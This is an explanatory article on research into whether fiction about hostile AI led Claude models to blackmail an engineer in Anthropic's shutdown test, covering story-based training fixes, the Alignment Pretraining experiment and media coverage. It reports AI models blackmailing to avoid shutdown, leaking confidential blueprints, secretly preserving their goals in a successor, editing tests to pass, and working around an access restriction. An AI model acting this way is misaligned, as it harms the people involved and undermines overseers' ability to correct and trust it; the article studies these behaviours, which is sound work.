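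The researchers then tried to change the model's expectations. They used a language model to write stories about AI characters who act in line with Claude's constitution, the document describing the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The narration explained why the character acted that way and how it set boundaries or stayed calm. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

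A small set of chats, in which the assistant gives careful advice to a human user facing an ethical dilemma, did better still. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this material cut the average rate across three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to roughly 1%. The researchers needed about 85 million tokens to match that with practice scenarios that resembled the tests. The result isn't directly comparable with the 19%, because the starting models and the tests differed. But the chats worked even though nobody threatens to switch off an AI in most of them.

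Giving reasons seems to be important. When the researchers trained a model on examples in which an AI simply passed up the chance to misbehave, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. The stories may have helped for the same reason, since a narrator can explain a character's motives at length. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories are necessary, and that any fiction about kind and ethical AI might work.

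Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. However, Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the test, which weakens this result as evidence for the new methods. Silicon Canals also points to a footnote in which Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was slightly above zero and that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. By then, the story of Kyle and his affair had spread widely online.

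### Models with different reading

Anthropic's researchers mostly started from models already trained on internet text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, controlled the training text from the beginning. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

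The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions for an AI assistant. They based one scenario on Agent-4's plan in *AI 2027* to make its successor loyal to itself. In that scenario, the assistant could build a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the current model's goals.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training. The added documents dealt with situations like those in the first set of questions. The researchers wrote none for the second set, so that set is a better test of whether the effect spreads to other situations.

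| What the model read | Questions that the added documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data affects how it predicts an AI will act. Documents about good behaviour helped on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, while those about bad behaviour did modest harm, and only on familiar ones. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered text contained hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, while the added documents often showed one considering the wrong action and rejecting it.

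All four models then went through the same assistant training. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25.

Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary model after assistant training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after assistant training. Whether these documents improve or worsen a model's behaviour can therefore depend on when they are added, and adding more of them doesn't always make it worse.

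The experiment has clear limits. The models chose between two written answers and were not given an email inbox they could misuse. They were far less capable than leading models, and their assistant training was simpler. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so the experiment could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Training on text about aligned AI also failed to prevent a known problem in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally.

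### Was it science fiction?

Neither study isolates published novels or films as the cause. The documents that Tice and colleagues added included imitation research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction passages and film summaries. Their filter removed general discussion of AI along with references to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from removing references to HAL and how much from removing technical papers about deceptive AI.

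Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones, so they did not test whether the bad stories cause bad behavior. Good stories could improve an AI system's behavior even if bad stories had not caused the problem, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, the most detailed criticism of the claim so far, makes this objection. "Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about something helps to bring it about. In the discussion below the post, its writer offers two other explanations that fit the same data. The model might have learned blackmail from stories about humans, with itself in the role of the disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many good stories could have overwhelmed the tendency.

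A commenter replies that the experiments do show that pretraining has a lasting influence, and that a problem's cause and its best cure can differ. That seems right, and the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. There is fairly good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but the main reason to attribute it to frightening fiction about AI, which is only one part of pretraining, is that the explanation is plausible.

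Two of Anthropic's own results from 2025 suggest that fiction is an incomplete explanation. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. All three were presumably trained on plenty of text about Skynet, so something else must account for much of the difference. In another scenario, the AI's goals clashed with the company's, but the emails guaranteed that it would not be shut down. Claude Opus 4 still leaked confidential blueprints to a supposed rival in 57% of those runs, which a plot about an AI fighting for its life can't explain.

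Rewards can also cause misbehaviour without any story to start it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. Standard safety training made the models behave well in chats but not when they worked with tools, the same gap that Kutasov and colleagues describe. When the researchers used documents to break the association between cheating and being bad, the broader misbehaviour disappeared. In this case, documents affected what the cheating led to, although they hadn't caused it.

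The unintended actions that Anthropic has since found outside such staged plots are less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, for example, Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee, a kind of behavior few novelists have written about.

A cleaner experiment would train several otherwise identical models, leaving one kind of text out of each model's training data: fiction about hostile AI, factual writing about hostile AI, or stories in which humans blackmail one another. All the models would then take the same test with an email inbox. Removing negotiation stories and uprising stories separately would show whether a model learns to make threats from characters who bargain. The experiment would be expensive, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a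 high-end chip and was still too weak to handle email. No independent group appears to have replicated either study yet. Outsiders can check Tice and colleagues' work because the models and data have been released, but Anthropic's experiments depend on its own models and training methods.

### A new charge against frightening fiction

Anthropic announced its findings on X in May 2026, saying it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That wording is vaguer than "science fiction" but more confident than the research behind it. Headlines left out most of the remaining doubt, though Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) presented the claim as Anthropic's opinion. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail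 attempts*, wrote that the company thought it had found the reason in "fictional stories online".

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) qualifies its headline well down the page, where it says that the 96% figure is not a real-world rate and that the stories are a plausible explanation but may not be a complete one. Silicon Canals corrected its earlier article on 3 October 2026, withdrawing the statement that science fiction was the proven cause.

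Older complaints about AI fiction were that it frightens people, distracts them or makes real warnings sound silly, all of which depend on what an audience believes. The new complaint is that stories could affect AI systems through their training data, even if every human reader recognizes the stories as nonsense. This complaint also applies to serious writing about AI risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* presented the finding as a problem with "AI doomerism". Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's announcement, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, Musk, who also spent years warning about AI, added, "Maybe me too."

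In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Ed Finn (2026) makes a gentler version of the argument. He compares the situation to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history and almost nothing else, and he wants developers to improve the models' "imagination diet". But he treats the link between the stories and Claude's behaviour as settled, which it isn't.

None of this is a good reason for writers to stop. Companies choose what their models read, as *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* points out, and most authors had no idea that anyone would use their work this way. Some objected when they found out, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. If text about misaligned AI harms models, so do safety research and accurate news reports about the attack on Hugging Face, and people need those. Tice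 and colleagues' results suggest a much easier remedy, since adding about 1% good material did more than removing most discussion of AI.

People disagree about how much the remedy would help with far more capable systems, and experiments on today's models can't settle the question. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that a superhuman AI would not need to get its ideas from fiction. A model trying to get its code to pass a set of tests can work out for itself that editing the tests would succeed, and seeking power is useful for nearly any goal. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports the opposite worry from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. If a model came to see itself as a superhuman AI, it might draw on what people have written about such systems, which is even grimmer than what they have written about chatbots.

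Developers are now commissioning hopeful fiction for machines as well as for people, so they have to decide what a good AI does when someone plans to delete it. Kutasov and colleagues give an example of how a model reasoned after training on the advice chats. Playing the AI that Kyle is about to wipe, the model considers raising concerns with management, but concludes that it should comply because the company has followed a proper process. Data also respected the proper process, but used it to refuse. A model trained to accept its own replacement is probably safer to work with than one that follows Data's example.
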